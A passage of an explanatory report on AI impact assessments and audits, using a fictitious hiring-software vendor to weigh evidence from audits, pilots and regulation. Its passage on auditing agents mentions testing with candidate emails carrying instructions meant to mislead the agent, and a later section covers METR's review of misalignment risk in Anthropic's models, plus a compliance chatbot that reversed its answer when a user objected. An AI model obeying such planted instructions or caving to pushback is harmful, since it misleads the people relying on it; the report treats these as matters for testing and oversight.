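| Mapping | Identify who is building what, interview them and start listing possible failures | Stakeholder map, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the development records exist | Checklist, model cards, datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity | Test results, risk chart |
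| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on changes | Mitigation plan, design history file, summary report |

The impact assessment comes at the start, and the auditors use it to decide what to test. They list the possible failures using failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team works through the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. The documents go into a design history file, an idea from medical devices, so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions. The file would be very useful to an outside auditor of Pellworth who wanted to know why the firm had picked the top fifth.

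Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented projects. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The auditors realise that it won't work for people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people, or for people from cultures where smiling isn't expected in formal portraits. The firm could train the model on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off unless the user turns it on. The second project screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm may break up a family and a missed case may leave a child in danger, so the firm may delay or cancel the project. These examples show how the stages fit together, but because they are invented, they aren't evidence that the method works in practice.

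Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models, which companies often keep from outsiders, and they can raise a problem before it harms anyone. But the paper acknowledges that they share an interest with the firm they are auditing. Under its method, auditors may also write some of the development records that are missing, which means they are partly checking their own work. Raji and colleagues do not specify how similar a system's performance must be across groups. A firm has to decide that before the tests, or it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

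### Updates, agents and the life of an opinion

An audit opinion applies to a particular date. BABL AI gave its opinion on Harver's results "as of" 4 November 2025. Under ISAE 3000, auditors have no duty to do further checks after the date of their report, but they must respond if they learn of something that might have changed the report had they known it at the time. If Pellworth's auditor later discovers that the scores came from the wrong version, the auditor must act. If Pellworth releases version 3.3, the old opinion remains correct about version 3.2 but is little evidence about the tool the bank is now using.

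If New York's law applies to Harver's platform, an employer could have used the November 2025 audit until early November 2026, when the newest applicant data behind it was about 17 months old. Lam and colleagues' criteria require the vendor to have repeated its analysis within the year before the audit began, or after any major update to the product, though the vendor has considerable discretion over what counts as "major".

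Testing the updated model may not be enough. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 works on audits that look beyond the model. It finds that faults can arise between the parts of one system, between the system and the people or setting around it, and between linked AI systems. In Pellworth's case, the ranking model could stay the same while a new file converter drops employment dates, recruiters start reading fewer names, or the supplier's language model represents the same CV differently. The review takes a rule from aerospace that would help here, which is that an auditor has to test the whole system to find faults in the whole system.

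This matters even more for an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited supervision. Suppose Pellworth adds an agent that reads the ranked list, emails candidates, answers their questions and books interviews. Equal selection rates in the ranking no longer settle much, since the agent might drop candidates who reply late or who ask for an adjustment because of a disability. The auditor would need to:

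- count outcomes by group at each step, up to the booked interview;
- check which accounts the agent can use and whether a person can stop it;
- give it the same case many times, because it may act differently each time;
- include difficult cases, such as a candidate whose email contains instructions meant to mislead the agent.

There are few established methods for this. Nearly two-thirds of the works that Davis and colleagues reviewed propose or conceptualise an audit method rather than apply an existing one. Under a third cover general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems (which handle several kinds of data, such as text and images). Their search ended in late 2024, so it misses more recent work on agents.

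An auditor can at least make clear when an opinion has expired. The report should list the version, the settings, the supplier's model and, for an agent, its permissions. It should also state which changes would require a new test. Pellworth could re-run the selection-rate test after every release and send the results to the bank, and the auditor could check a sample of those runs at the next annual audit. The bank would have to compare the version in the report with the one its recruiters use, which is easy if Pellworth displays the version number on their screens.

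## Do assessments find harms and change systems?

An auditor can confirm that the assessment of Pellworth's hiring tool is accurate, but not that writing it helped anyone. The process may lead someone at the fictitious vendor to notice a harm nobody had thought of, make the document clearer or more complete, or prompt the firm to change the product, as Pellworth did when it stopped using the time since an applicant's last job. Evidence of one of these benefits doesn't prove the others, because a team can notice a harm, describe it well and release the product unchanged.

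There is fair evidence that assessments help people notice harms, and some evidence that a better format helps readers. The evidence that systems change as a result comes mostly from the people who ran the assessments. None of the main studies measures how much harm an assessment prevented.

### Noticing harms

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested templates from Canada's Treasury Board, the US government's CIO Council and Microsoft on 38 university students during an 80-minute online class. Each team of three or four students completed one template for an imagined video chatbot, with members playing a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose version, and the other half assessed a version that held first interviews with job applicants.

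Before and after the exercise, each student chose the most urgent of seven values, such as fairness or safety. Half of them changed their choice. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a scale where 5 meant "very concerned". Afterward, some students named issues that none had listed before, including job losses and the need for audit trails, and more students suggested specific remedies.

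The students' new concerns matched the questions in their templates. All five students who added stereotyping to their lists had used Microsoft's template, which has a question about it. Several students began to worry about children after using the US template, the only one with a question about people under 18. People may therefore miss harms that their template leaves out. If Pellworth's staff had used a template that never mentioned employment history, they might not have thought of career gaps.

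The experiment had no group that discussed the chatbot for the same length of time without a template, so discussion alone might explain some of the change. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and call their figures suggestive. The chatbot was also imaginary, so nobody could check whether the students' concerns were real faults.

In the largest study of assessments of real products, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) analysed 107 assessments at an audio-streaming platform that operates in more than 180 countries. They also interviewed eight engineers, product leaders and staff who helped teams with the process. Product teams answered more than two dozen questions about systems for recommendations, personalisation and subscriptions, including one about realistic worst cases and another about where performance might vary.

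Many of the answers were specific enough to investigate:

| Kind of harm | Example from the assessments |
|---|---|
| Lost opportunity | A model that compiles an artist's work skips artists with too few tracks |
| Lost money or access | A system error ends a genuine user's subscription |
| Poor representation | Listeners don't see content in their own language |
| Worse service | Listeners in new markets get less relevant recommendations because there is less data about them |

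Ashar and colleagues had no independent list of the platform's harms to compare with those the teams noticed, so the teams might have found most of the problems or only a few. They also reported that a team can miss harms because several systems often combine to produce what a listener sees, and a team that owns one of them may not know what happens before or after its part.

Dutch government bodies, including municipalities, the tax administration and the education inspectorate, tried a more conversational method in 2023. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes their fifteen pilots of FRAIA, the Dutch template for assessing fundamental rights. In each session, between three and twenty people, including lawyers and technical staff, worked through the questions together with a moderator. The standard format took five hours in total.

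Initially sceptical participants were pleasantly surprised, and many said they better understood why rights and ethics were worth discussing. In some pilots, the group found no effect on a fundamental right but did find an ethical problem serious enough to raise with the people responsible. They would have missed it if they had read the form strictly.

These results probably make the method look better than it is. All the organisations volunteered, and the organisers struggled to find enough. Utrecht University, which developed FRAIA, also supervised eight of the pilots, and the interior ministry, which paid for them, wanted to promote FRAIA's use. The participants' enthusiasm is still useful evidence that staff will talk frankly when someone sets aside the time, and that kind of discussion is hard to get from a form that one engineer completes alone.

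### Improving the document

People deciding whether to buy or approve a system may not have time to read a long report. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested a one-page alternative. The card states the system's purpose and its risk level under the EU AI Act, then lists its benefits, its risks and the measures taken against those risks. It also lists where readers can report a problem.

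The researchers recruited 235 people for an online experiment. Some were AI developers, some were compliance experts, and the rest were members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. Each participant used either the card or a full report to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

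This is the clearest evidence that changing a document's format can help its readers. The task was fairly realistic, since compliance staff write such recommendations. But the experiment began with a finished assessment, so it can't show whether the card helps anyone find a harm. If Pellworth had never examined career gaps, its card would leave them out too, and a reader would reach the wrong conclusion sooner. A client should get the card with the full assessment attached, and an auditor should check that the card includes the most serious findings.

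Several organisations in the Dutch pilots couldn't tell whether they had written enough to answer a question adequately, and FRAIA gave them no guidelines. Straatman and colleagues worried that staff would treat the assessment as a checkbox exercise and give the answers they thought were wanted.

FRAIA's evaluators also point out that a team has a reason to stop or change a project if it finds that the algorithm would affect people's rights disproportionately, but finding no such effect doesn't mean the project should go ahead, because the form doesn't test anything. For this reason they call FRAIA "insufficient as a tool for accountability/assurance/conformance". A vendor that offers clients a completed FRAIA as proof of safety is going against the evaluators' advice.

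IT departments often wrote Canada's early federal assessments. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that officials there believe quality improves when lawyers and programme specialists take part, and that one official credits this approach with better assessments from the immigration department. This is plausible, but it is the officials' impression, not a measured comparison. The published forms for the Employment Insurance model and the Knockri hiring pilot each contain contradictory answers that a colleague from another department might have caught.

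### Canada's missing assessments

Canadian departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum. In November 2025 the government released its first register of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems from 42 institutions in it.

Twenty-two is about 5 percent of 409, but that isn't a compliance rate, mainly because most of the systems in the register probably don't need an assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on peer review* explains that the Directive applies to tools that make or support an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. A program that summarises documents for staff normally wouldn't qualify. Das and colleagues found that 86 percent of the registered systems serve internal efficiency,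 which leaves about 57 others.

Fifty-seven is also the wrong denominator. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the government extended the Directive to internal services in 2023, so some internal systems do need an assessment. Knockri's tool was one of these, since it scored candidates for government jobs. Some systems outside the 86 percent may need no assessment, such as a public chatbot that answers general questions and makes no decisions about people.

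Timing explains more of the difference. The register includes early-stage projects, and departments have until launch to publish their assessments. Existing systems had longer, until 24 June 2026, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting the NIST framework to Canada. The count of assessments is also fifteen months older than the register, so it leaves out any published in between.

The register doesn't show how many assessments are missing. According to the OECD, officials assembled it from existing sources, including published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A system that a department never documented could therefore be absent from both the register and the list of assessments, and comparing the two would not reveal it. Das and colleagues list the fields in each entry, such as the developer, the data sources and the main users,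 but none of the listed fields gives an impact level or links to an assessment.

The department could make a proper check possible by adding one field for each system. The field would state whether the system supports a decision about a client, and either link to the assessment or give the reason there isn't one. An outside reader could then dispute that reason.

More broadly, Das and colleagues criticize the register for describing AI systems as reliable tools and including little about the people who use them. Entries tend to cover technical capabilities but not staff training, uncertainty or how much discretion an official keeps. An impact assessment should provide this missing information, so a long register is a poor substitute for even a few good assessments.

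### Changing the product

Ashar and colleagues credit the assessments at the streaming platform with several changes. Teams set up formal projects that improved recommendations and search. They limited the data they used to what the product needed, which went further than privacy law required, and added safeguards against promoting content by accident. The platform also gained better data for tracking its effects.

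This is the best evidence that assessments lead companies to change their systems, but it has large gaps. Ashar and colleagues don't report how many of the 107 assessments led to a change, or how much any change helped listeners or artists. They conducted the assessments themselves, so they were partly judging their own work. They also didn't compare these teams with teams that hadn't completed an assessment, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

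They explain more about why a team can identify a problem and then leave it alone. Some teams didn't know how to measure fairness in their system, or how large a gap should worry them. Some had inherited old code that nobody fully understood. Others depended on another team's data and couldn't persuade that team to fix a fault. Many lacked the time and engineers to run the tests the company's guidance called for, and struggled to put this work ahead of other commitments until the company made it a formal priority.

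Moral encouragement didn't help much. Hearing only that the work was "the right thing to do" didn't always motivate staff, especially when they saw the process as overhead. Practical guidance helped more because it gave people tasks they could finish. Trained representatives helped teams get fixes into their product plans, and recognition from managers showed staff that the work counted. Teams also asked for missing resources, such as thresholds for fairness measures, dashboards that split results by group, and examples of colleagues who had done the work well.

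Pellworth already has such a threshold for applicants with long career gaps. If an engineer sees these applicants' share of the top fifth fall below it, the engineer doesn't have to persuade anyone that the drop is serious. Without a threshold, the engineer would have to make that case later, when a client is waiting for a release.

The Dutch pilots show how an assessment can fail to influence a decision even when the discussion is good. Some organisations hadn't settled who had asked for the assessment, who would receive it, or whether it would affect the choice to proceed. For them, the pilot was mostly an introduction to the method. Outside developers who took part found it instructive but slow, and some said they would have to charge clients for the extra hours. One described a possible "catch-22" in which the team may not know enough to answer the questions early in a project, when changes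 are easy to make.

The evaluation was not designed to follow the algorithms after the sessions. Straatman and colleagues collected feedback at the end of the sessions and made it untraceable to any organisation, so readers can't check whether anyone fixed a particular concern.

### When affected people take part: San José

The people who might be harmed took little part in any of these exercises. At the streaming platform, the assessors had no direct contact with people who had experienced a harm, a limitation that Ashar and colleagues acknowledge. In the classroom, students played the role of users. Some Dutch organisations asked what a citizens' panel would add.

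In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, told staff to explore whether object-detection software could help enforce a rule against parking in one place for more than 72 hours. Planetizen's *San Jose Is Training AI to Identify Homeless Camps* (2024) reports that city employees began driving a vehicle with a camera through one district that December, and that several technology companies used the footage to train their software. The software was meant to detect potholes, dumped rubbish and blocked bike lanes, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

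The city's privacy office was already working with Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab on an assessment by residents and community groups. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that many residents feared the city would use the software to punish people living in vehicles rather than to find them housing or support. They wanted to know the software's purpose. They also asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters, questions that would not have come up in a test of the software's accuracy.

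*The Guardian* ran a front-page story on the pilot before the assessment was finished. The public reaction was fierce, and the city said it would reassess the project. The city then dropped the goal of detecting tents and lived-in vehicles and focused on road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

Young and Kneese, who come from the organisation that ran the assessment, conclude that the newspaper article influenced the city more than the assessment did. This is believable because it goes against their obvious interest in crediting their own work. But the case doesn't show that the city would have ignored the residents. Officials had planned to use the residents' comments before any wider adoption, and the article appeared before they reached that point. The press may have forced the city to act, and the assessment may have given it a better idea of what to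 do instead.

Who takes part also matters. Most of the residents the assessors heard from worked for immigrants' rights, while the city directly contacted organisations representing homeless people. Assessors can consult the community and still hear mainly from advocates for those most at risk, or from people who work on a related issue. Pellworth had the same difficulty when a disability organisation declined to take part.

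Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers, publish early findings and hold some sessions in public, while keeping private sessions for people at the greatest risk. City staff told them that an earlier, public assessment could have answered some of the concerns in the article. They also suggest working with journalists. Vendors are unlikely to share records with an assessor who may talk to reporters, and Young and Kneese admit that assessors could lose the cooperation they need to examine a system.

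The approach has since spread a little. According to Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, a summary of the lab's first three pilots, the lab also tested participatory assessment on a support service for gender-based violence in South Africa and on a commercial wellness product in San Francisco. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), written with the GovAI Coalition, guides government staff through identifying affected groups and asking for their views before adopting a system, but department leaders still decide whether to act on the answers.

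### Assessments checked or drafted by software

Many firms would like to automate their compliance paperwork. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve public tools, chosen from an initial set of 45, that are meant to show a firm what the Act requires of its system. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical evidence such as a model's documentation or test results. One of the questionnaires received an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

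The researchers recorded which parts of the Act each tool covered at all:

| Subject | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | 10 |
| Whether a system is high-risk | 10 |
| General duties of providers | 6 |
| Risk management | 5 |
| General duties of clients | 5 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | 3 |

The tools are much better at classifying systems than at explaining the work that follows. A county council that used one to check its duties for Pellworth's hiring software would probably learn that such software is high-risk, but might never learn that the council had to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Even the count of 3 may be too high, because the researchers checked only whether a tool covered an article, not whether its advice was legally correct.

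Tao and colleagues also ran six imagined systems, including one that screened CVs, through the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. On average, 65 percent of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is proper, since the answer can depend on facts the tool doesn't have, but the reports often left out which fact was missing. Of the 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 gave no instruction that a reader could carry out. Most of those 168 named a legal duty, which is the purpose of some of the tools. If naming a duty counts as useful guidance, only about 15 percent of the 220 sentences lack it.

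The researchers saw no tool check whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before it reached a conclusion, which is the most serious weakness for impact assessments. A user who misunderstands "biometric identification" gets a report that describes the wrong system. One chatbot labeled a system prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. In another test, which ran the same prompt through the same chatbot with two language models, GPT-5 correctly called the system high-risk, but the older GPT-4o wrongly called it prohibited.

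Newer models should make fewer legal mistakes of this kind, and most of the twelve tools didn't use a language model. The study covers tools that check a firm's duties, not software that writes a whole assessment, so it is only indirect evidence about drafting. But drafting software has the same problem of missing facts. A language model could write a fluent account of Pellworth's tool from the sales brochure and the technical manual. Neither mentions that recruiters stop reading after fifty names. If nobody supplies that fact, the model can only leave it out or invent something plausible.

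Clear writing also used to give auditors some evidence that a firm had thought hard about its product, because a vague or muddled assessment suggested that it hadn't. Tao and colleagues warn that as polished compliance documents become easier to produce, outside auditors will find it harder to spot inaccuracies in them. An auditor reviewing a drafted assessment should give no credit for how thorough the writing sounds and should trace more of the claims back to records.

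Software could still compare the version number in an assessment with the release log, recalculate the selection rates from the test file, and flag complaints that match none of the listed harms. These checks are useful because they start from evidence rather than a firm's description of itself. Tao and colleagues recommend that tools save the facts, assumptions and steps behind each result so that others can repeat it. A vendor that drafts with a language model could apply the same rule by linking every factual sentence to a record and having a named employee confirm it.

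If a model completes the form in two minutes, losing the discussion may matter more. Dutch participants valued hearing colleagues explain their decisions, and one said written answers alone didn't do justice to the conversation. The firm would have the document, but its staff would not have spent the five hours in which someone might have noticed the harm.

### Measuring harm prevented

Researchers can't observe a harm that never happened, so they have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the assessment. None of these studies made that comparison. Obermeyer and colleagues came closer by measuring how much a new target reduced the bias in the health-care algorithm. But they were conducting an outside investigation rather than an impact assessment, and they tested the new target on records without counting how many patients got better care.

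Even when a product has clearly changed, it is hard to measure how much harm the change prevented. Pellworth raised the share of applicants with long career gaps who reach the top fifth from 11 to 16 percent. At the bank, which has about 900 such applicants a year, that would put 45 more of them in the top fifth. But the top fifth has a fixed size, so 45 other people would drop out of it. Recruiters read only the top eighth, so some of the 45 who moved up would gain nothing. Pellworth might also have removed the feature anyway after a complaint. Measuring the harm prevented would require knowing who got interviews under each version, and whether the people who lost places had been ahead for a good reason.

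A randomised trial would deal with the last of Pellworth's difficulties. Researchers would assign some systems to an assessment and others to the usual process, then count how many in each group caused serious harm. The number of systems needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of systems that cause serious harm without and with an assessment. The constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of finding one when none exists. If 10 percent of systems cause serious harm and assessments cut that to 5 percent, the trial would need about 430 systems in each group, or 860 in all, which is more than twice the number in Canada's federal register. It would need many more if serious harm is rarer or assessments help less.

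A large company that plans to assess all its systems anyway could run a smaller, more practical test by choosing at random which teams go first. While the other teams wait, it could compare assessed and unassessed systems on a measure available for all of them, such as the gap in error rates between groups of users. This usually takes far fewer systems than comparing counts of rare disasters. The company should also record each concern, the decision about it, the release that fixed it, and the figures before and after. The streaming platform had enough systems to try this, and its teams had already written down their concerns.

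## When should a client or regulator rely on an audited assessment?

No study has measured how much harm assessments prevent, so a client can't trust a vendor's assessment on the assumption that assessments generally work. The client has to judge the particular document, and the vendor usually controls most of what went into it. Pellworth, the fictitious hiring-software vendor, writes its own assessment, decides which groups to test, picks and pays the auditor, and decides who sees the result. It could do all of this honestly and still make its software look better than it is. For instance, it could truthfully say that career gaps are not a protected characteristic and leave them out of the scope, which would also benefit Pellworth.

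A client or regulator should rely on an audited assessment only for the statements the auditor tested. It can give those statements more weight if the vendor could not have chosen a lenient auditor or hidden a bad result.

*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), by the law professor Andrew Selbst, gives the fullest account of why firms distort assessments. A law that requires assessments has to leave firms some discretion, because only they know enough about their systems to do the work. Firms then interpret the duty through their existing habits, above all avoiding liability and making a profit. Even when acting in good faith, a lawyer at Pellworth might advise staff not to write down a suspicion about career gaps, since a rejected applicant could later use the document in court, and a product manager might treat the assessment as finished once every box has some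 text in it.

In interviews for *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), AI auditors at one Dutch accountancy firm told Sewandono that clients mainly wanted assurance to manage their stakeholders and reputation. Auditors at one firm can't represent the whole market, but a company that buys an audit to help its reputation has little use for a bad finding.

Selbst still wants the law to require assessments. He separates the goal of making firms consider and reduce harm early from the goal of creating records that policymakers can learn from. He expects that firms' incentives will obstruct the first goal, at least in the short term. The second doesn't need full compliance, because a regulator can learn what firms measure and what they ignore even from a self-serving record. He thinks assessments could also, over time, help engineers see this work as a normal part of their job.

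This is a good argument to make to a legislature, but it doesn't help the bank that has to decide this month whether to buy Pellworth's tool. The argument also depends on regulators getting the records, which Colorado's repealed law would not have guaranteed.

### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software for video interviews and job assessments. In 2019 a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company. In January 2021 HireVue published the outcome of an audit by ORCAA, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm, and announced that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. According to HireVue's press release, the auditor had concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

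Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and disputed how HireVue had presented it. In *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021), he explained that ORCAA had examined one narrow use, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The audit did not cover the facial analysis or the employee performance predictions that had drawn most of the criticism. A reader of the press release could easily have thought the audit cleared HireVue's products in general.

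An audit can leave a misleading impression even if nobody falsifies anything. The auditor can do careful work within an agreed scope, and the vendor's marketing staff can then describe the results without mentioning that scope. HireVue also restricted how people could share the report, so few readers could correct the impression. An auditor could reduce this problem by reserving the right in its contract to correct the vendor publicly.

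### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's bias-audit law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring tools to post a summary of the yearly audit online and notify applicants. Vendors therefore don't decide whether the summary is published, and the tools' developers don't have to publish anything themselves.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so about 4.6 percent of the employers had posted an audit.

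The other 95 percent of employers in the study may not have broken the law. An employer has to publish an audit only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and the employer decides whether it does. A missing audit could mean that the employer uses no such tool, has decided its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation is right. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) overlook this uncertainty in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* when they write that fewer than 5 percent of "covered employers" published an audit, since nobody knows how many of the 391 employers were covered.

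The city's own enforcement did little to settle the matter. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a review by the New York State Comptroller, reports that the responsible city department looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place, so other complaints may not have reached it. Applicants who don't know the software exists are also unlikely to complain.

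Even if the law were perfectly enforced, some employers would have an incentive to avoid publishing an audit. A first violation costs at most $500, while a published audit with a poor ratio could help a rejected applicant build a discrimination case. An employer with a poor ratio may find it cheaper to decide that its recruiters still exercise discretion and that the law therefore doesn't apply.

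Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law produced some useful public documents, but a regulator can't infer anything from how few there are, and the employers who published may well be the ones with good results.

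### METR and Anthropic's risk report

An outside reviewer can agree with a firm's conclusion and still reject its reasons. METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, did this with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers much more general systems than a hiring tool, but like an impact assessment, it sets out how the models could cause harm, what protects against this, and how much risk remains. One section deals with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. That section includes a review by Claude itself, which is far from independent.

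In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

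The summary "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be accurate but misleading, because it omits why the risk is low. If the reason is the model's limited capabilities, the conclusion could stop being true with the next model, and the methods in the report might not reveal the change. A client reading Pellworth's audit should also look at the reasons behind its conclusion. An auditor might agree that the tool does little harm at the bank, but only because recruiters there currently ignore most of its scores. That finding would not reassure a client whose recruiters follow the scores.

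METR had found the same pattern before. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. According to METR, Anthropic based its judgement of the models' abilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

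Such a survey is weak evidence about a large staff. Suppose the 16 people had been a random sample and had all answered "no". If a share p of the staff would have said "yes", the chance of getting no "yes" answers would be (1 − p)¹⁶, which falls below 5 percent only when p is above 17 percent. Even a unanimous survey would therefore have been consistent with about one in six of the staff disagreeing.

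The terms of these reviews matter as much as the findings. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers had much greater access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected important evidence.

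Better access therefore made the reviewers better informed but gave readers less to check, so readers had to trust METR more, and some don't trust it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluators will produce meaningful oversight.

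METR's willingness to publish criticism is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Still, a reader can't know whether a reviewer without such ties would have been more critical.

### What vendors and civil society groups want

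Workday, the human resources software company, argues for self-assessment in *Impact Assessments*, a paper it produced with the consultancy Access Partnership. It prefers impact assessments to compulsory third-party audits because companies already do similar work for privacy law, assessments don't depend on technical standards that barely exist, and firms can adapt them as AI changes. It also warns that companies may shop around for an auditor with favourable methods, criteria and scope.

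Workday has an obvious interest in marking its own work, but the warning about auditor shopping is sound. Suppose a faulty tool has a 20 percent chance of passing any one audit. If the vendor can hire up to three auditors in turn and publish only a pass, the chance that it gets one is:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

This assumes that the auditors make their mistakes independently. A client who sees the certificate can't tell whether it came from the first attempt or the third.

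The same problem is worse with self-assessment, since a vendor can rerun its own tests as often as it likes. Workday partly accepts this, suggesting that policymakers may want "regulatory backstops" behind companies' own assessments. Its argument about standards is dated, because it was made in 2022, before ISO/IEC published its standards for managing AI, but those standards still don't set a pass mark for a hiring tool.

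Many civil society groups want outsiders to assess AI systems. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights organisation, says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more perspectives and expertise, compared with internal reviews. But CDT also warns that evaluators still struggle to build tests that measure what they are meant to measure, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

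The companion paper, CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people, and cites New York City's law as one whose scope was too narrow to change much. CDT finds several models in the current US proposals, which come from companies, state laws, bills in Congress and the executive branch. The right-hand column of the table below adds a weakness that each model would have to overcome.

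| Model | What the outsider does | A likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of particular uses | Checks, for example, hiring tools | Firms may decide that their tool falls outside the definition |
| Independent verification organisations | Certify models against set claims or requirements | Vendors may choose the most lenient one |
| A single testing body, wholly or partly independent | Tests systems itself | Its blind spots affect every product |
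| Government approval | Assesses a system before release | Officials may lack staff or face political pressure |
| Embedded evaluators | Work inside the AI company | They may need the company's goodwill to stay |

The choice matters most when passing the audit brings a legal benefit. If certification gave Pellworth a defence against discrimination claims, a lenient audit would do more harm than no audit, because it would misinform the bank and also deprive a rejected applicant of a remedy.

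Audit firms have their own interests in this debate. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises a "giant loophole" in a White House deal on AI and asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, but Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain customers if governments insisted on accreditation.

### Independence and access

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They also say AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.

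These are sensible minimum rules, but a firm can follow them and still influence its auditor. Even if Pellworth pays a fixed fee whatever the result, the auditor still hopes to be hired again next year. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds similar gaps in the Forum's longer set of conditions. The check on employment misses people who recently left the company, past consultants and people with a pending job offer. Donors to an evaluator can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman thinks no such rule can deal with the evaluator's wish for future access.

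The most direct solution is for someone other than the vendor to choose the auditor. The bank could pick one and have Pellworth pay a fee set in advance, or a regulator could assign auditors from an accredited pool.

Access rules are just as important, since an independent auditor can do little without access to the system. Amnesty International tried to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links people's records across government databases. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, it didn't get access and had to publish its methodology and human rights findings instead. Diakopoulos argues that access should depend on the question the auditor is trying to answer. The auditor of Pellworth's tool needs to run applications through it to test selection rates, and may also need the training data to find out why the rates differ.

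Giving an auditor more access doesn't guarantee a useful result, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. An auditor could spend a month in Pellworth's office and never ask how many names recruiters read. So a client should ask what the auditor did with the access, and what they requested but didn't get.

### Publication

Whether a client or regulator can rely on an audited assessment depends heavily on whether it is published. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, writing for Eticas, which has audited AI systems for a decade, looked for second- and third-party audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty published in ten years, and only about ten to fifteen on the strictest definition. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms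 in Latin America alone.

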